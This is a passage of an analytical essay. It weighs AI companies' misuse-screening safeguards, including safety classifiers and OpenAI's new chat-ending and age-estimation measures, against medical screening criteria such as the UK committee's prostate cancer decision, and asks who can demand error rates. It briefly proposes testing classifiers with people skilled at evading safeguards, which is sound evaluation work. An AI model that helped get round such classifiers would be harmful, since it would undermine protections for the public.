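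Researchers can at least test an earlier step. A repeat of Hong's laboratory trial could add a third group that uses the AI models with their safety classifiers on, to show how much of the models' help the classifiers remove. The test would work best on tasks where AI clearly helps, such as computer-based biology. The researchers should also recruit people who are good at getting round safeguards, since ordinary volunteers would make the classifiers look more effective than they are.

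Even a very good result would show only that the classifiers make one step harder. Any estimate of the number of pandemics prevented would still depend on guesses about how many people try to cause one and what else they could use. For catastrophic misuse, a company can reasonably go ahead with screening on this kind of evidence, but it shouldn't describe the evidence as proof that screening saves lives.

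### Whether the criteria restrain anyone in medicine

People don't necessarily follow published screening criteria. In *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age*, Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues collected over 50 lists of such criteria from the previous 40 years. They quote R. J. Pollitt, a specialist in newborn screening, who complained that countries nominally start from the same ten principles yet reach very different decisions, and that there is "no generally accepted way of using these principles" as objective tools. Other critics find the criteria too vague to assess consistently. Andermann and colleagues regard decisions to start and fund genetic screening as ultimately political.

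The best evidence on the other side is that the UK National Screening Committee does turn down popular proposals.

#### The British decision on prostate cancer

Prostate cancer kills about 12,000 people a year in the UK, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC opens consultation on draft prostate cancer screening recommendation* (2025). It is the country's most common cancer without a national screening programme, although the PSA blood test has existed for decades. If public pressure could make a committee recommend screening, it should have done so in this case.

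In November 2025 the UK National Screening Committee drafted a recommendation to screen only men with harmful variants of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 genes. After receiving nearly 1,000 responses in 12 weeks, almost 900 from members of the public, it narrowed the recommendation. The committee's *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting* (2026) explains that talks with geneticists had convinced members that BRCA1 variants don't raise the risk enough to justify screening. Under the final recommendation, men aged 45 to 61 who have both a BRCA2 variant and a family history of certain cancers would take a PSA test every two years.

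Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026) reports that the British government accepted the recommendation on 2 June 2026 and expects to start screening in England in 2027. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland decide for themselves.

About 8 in 10 men with a raised PSA result do not have prostate cancer, but the test's positive predictive value of 20% is still over a hundred times higher than that of the imaginary AI service. The committee refused wider screening because the follow-up can leave a man incontinent or impotent, often for a cancer that would never have hurt him. Doctors can monitor slow-growing tumours instead of treating them, but this only partly solves the problem. In a trial cited by Cancer Research UK, over 60% of monitored men had been treated by 15 years. Some needed treatment, while others may have been too anxious to wait.

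New evidence could reverse the refusal. The government is paying for three more years of work on the committee's statistical model, which can take in new peer-reviewed evidence, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *The UK NSC's prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026). The committee could not tell whether screening would do Black men more good than harm. The government also added £18 million to TRANSFORM, a screening trial that now has £60 million. Prostate Cancer UK's *NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening for men with BRCA2 variant* reports that the extra money will let the trial invite all Black men aged 45 to 74 who haven't had a recent PSA test. The committee expects to finish its next review in 2029 or 2030.

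In its *Screening Update*, the charity Prostate Cancer Research strongly disagrees with the decision, objecting that it leaves out most men at higher risk. Campaigners were still pressing the government in October.

#### The opposite advice in America

In November 2026 the American Cancer Society began recommending regular PSA testing for men, according to *American Cancer Society Updates Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines* (Shroff, 2026). *Co-authors explain why ACS strengthened prostate cancer screening guidelines* (The Cancer Letter, 2026) reports the society's argument that new evidence and technology can now "mitigate harm while preserving benefit". Two expert bodies reached nearly opposite conclusions within eight months, much as Pollitt complained.

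Some of the difference comes from their roles. The British committee advises governments on whether to invite millions of healthy men for a test, while the American society publishes guidelines and doesn't run a national programme. Britain's refusal doesn't ban the test, and men can still discuss it with their doctors.

National totals can't settle the dispute over PSA testing. The United States has about five times the UK's population, and this year it is expected to have six times as many prostate cancer diagnoses but only three times as many deaths. Supporters of testing can cite the relatively low number of deaths, and critics can cite the relatively high number of diagnoses, but the two countries also differ in the age of their populations and in treatment.

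The criteria don't determine the decision, but they gave the committee a public reason to refuse and a list of what would change its mind. One case can't prove that the criteria caused the refusal, since the members might have refused anyway. But without the criteria, the members would have found it much harder to explain why they had made the programme smaller after hundreds of members of the public wrote in.

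### Who can demand error rates from an AI company

The British committee only gives advice, but ministers, who would have to pay for a programme, listen to it. An AI company proposes its own screening, pays for it, holds the data and judges the results, though several outsiders have some influence.

| Who judges | Access to error rates | Power over the screening |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | Can change or end it at any time |
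| US government testers | Whatever the company agrees to share | Mostly advice, though other officials can restrict a model |
| European Commission | Can demand information and test models | Can require safeguards, restrict a model or fine the company |
| Courts | Can order disclosure during a lawsuit | Can award damages or order changes |
| Outside evaluators | Usually need the company's permission | Can publish criticism |

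Testers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have worked with developers under voluntary agreements. The export controls of June 2026 were mandatory, but according to Anthropic, the government didn't explain the security concern in its letter, so it is very unlikely to have set an acceptable error rate there.

The European Commission has the strongest standing powers on this list. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by requiring developers to provide information needed to check compliance, running its own evaluations and, in serious cases, having a model withdrawn. It could presumably ask how much dangerous material a classifier misses, because the Act obliges developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks. It would have a weaker basis for asking how many biologists the classifier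 wrongly blocks.

A separate European law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to requiring publication. Online services that moderate content automatically must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems. The law mainly concerns material that users post for others, and it is unclear how far it covers private chatbot conversations.

European data protection authorities may have the clearest power to stop a screening programme, because they can forbid a company from processing personal data. Italy's authority used this power against ChatGPT in 2023 over concerns about training data and age checks, not misuse screening. The service was unavailable in Italy for about a month.

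Courts usually get involved after someone has been hurt. The family suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge may obtain internal records that no regulator has published. A student whose question about giraffes is blocked by a filter has lost too little to sue over, even if the same thing happens to a million other students.

Outside evaluators can investigate more deeply, but mostly by invitation. METR could publish its critical review of Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic chose not to use its veto. In November, OpenAI announced a broader arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI systems, will work on site to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. Rules will cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This could be a big improvement if the assessors are allowed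 to publish a missed-case rate that OpenAI dislikes.

Evaluators who don't need permission see much less. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such a group can test the chatbot's answers, but it can't count the real conversations that the safeguards wrongly stopped.

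Most of these outsiders push companies towards stricter screening. Victims sue over attacks that a company missed, and governments worry about future attacks. Data protection authorities are a partial exception, but their job is to protect privacy. None of them has the British committee's task of weighing the harm a programme does to healthy people and refusing the programme if it does too much.

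### OpenAI's planned safety report

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would publish a Community Safety Report on violence prevention and related issues, including how well its safeguards work. Rijo reports that the first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data".

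OpenAI announced new safeguards at the same time. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). It will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons, even if nothing suggests they mean harm. OpenAI estimates users' ages automatically, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through another company.

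OpenAI hasn't said which figures it will publish. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't include the number of chats ended, the number of accounts banned, or the error rate for the age estimates. Rijo observes that OpenAI has promised only "meaningful findings" and will decide for itself which findings qualify.

The medical criteria suggest a much more specific list.

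| Group of criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Condition | A definition of the behaviour OpenAI screens for, an estimate of how common it is, and what happened to flagged users whom staff did not refer to the police |
| Test | The share of flags that reviewers judged correct, the number of missed cases in a sample of unflagged chats, and how often the age estimate is wrong in each direction |
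| Intervention | Chats ended, accounts paused, parents notified and police referrals, with the outcome of each referral where OpenAI knows it |
| Programme | A comparison with similar users who did not yet have the safeguard, including what harmless users lost |
| Implementation | The number of reviewers, how long flags wait, the results of appeals, and each change of cut-off with the reason for it |

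OpenAI could supply much of this from its own records. One reviewer, spending five minutes on each flag, could check a random sample of 1,000 in about two weeks. Outcomes of police referrals are harder to obtain, because the police may not share them. Some details, such as the exact cut-off, would help attackers, so OpenAI could give those to its embedded assessors instead of publishing them.

Anonymised examples are a poor substitute because OpenAI will choose them, and even an honest selection would favour dramatic cases. Readers would learn what a success looks like, but not how many harmless users had their chats ended for each one.

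The new power to end chats would be well suited to a trial, because nobody can be confident that it helps. Ending a chat abruptly might interrupt a dangerous fixation, but it might also cut off a lonely person from their only encouragement to get help, or send them to a model without safeguards. OpenAI could end chats for a random half of the accounts that meet its threshold and have ChatGPT continue with supportive replies for the rest. Anyone who described a concrete plan would go straight to human reviewers and stay out of the trial.

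Within a month, the company could compare how many users in each group had returned to violent subjects, opened new accounts or accepted an offer of help. This comparison would still come too late to add much to the first report. OpenAI said on 30 October that the safeguards would start to appear over the following weeks, so the report can include at most two months of data on them.
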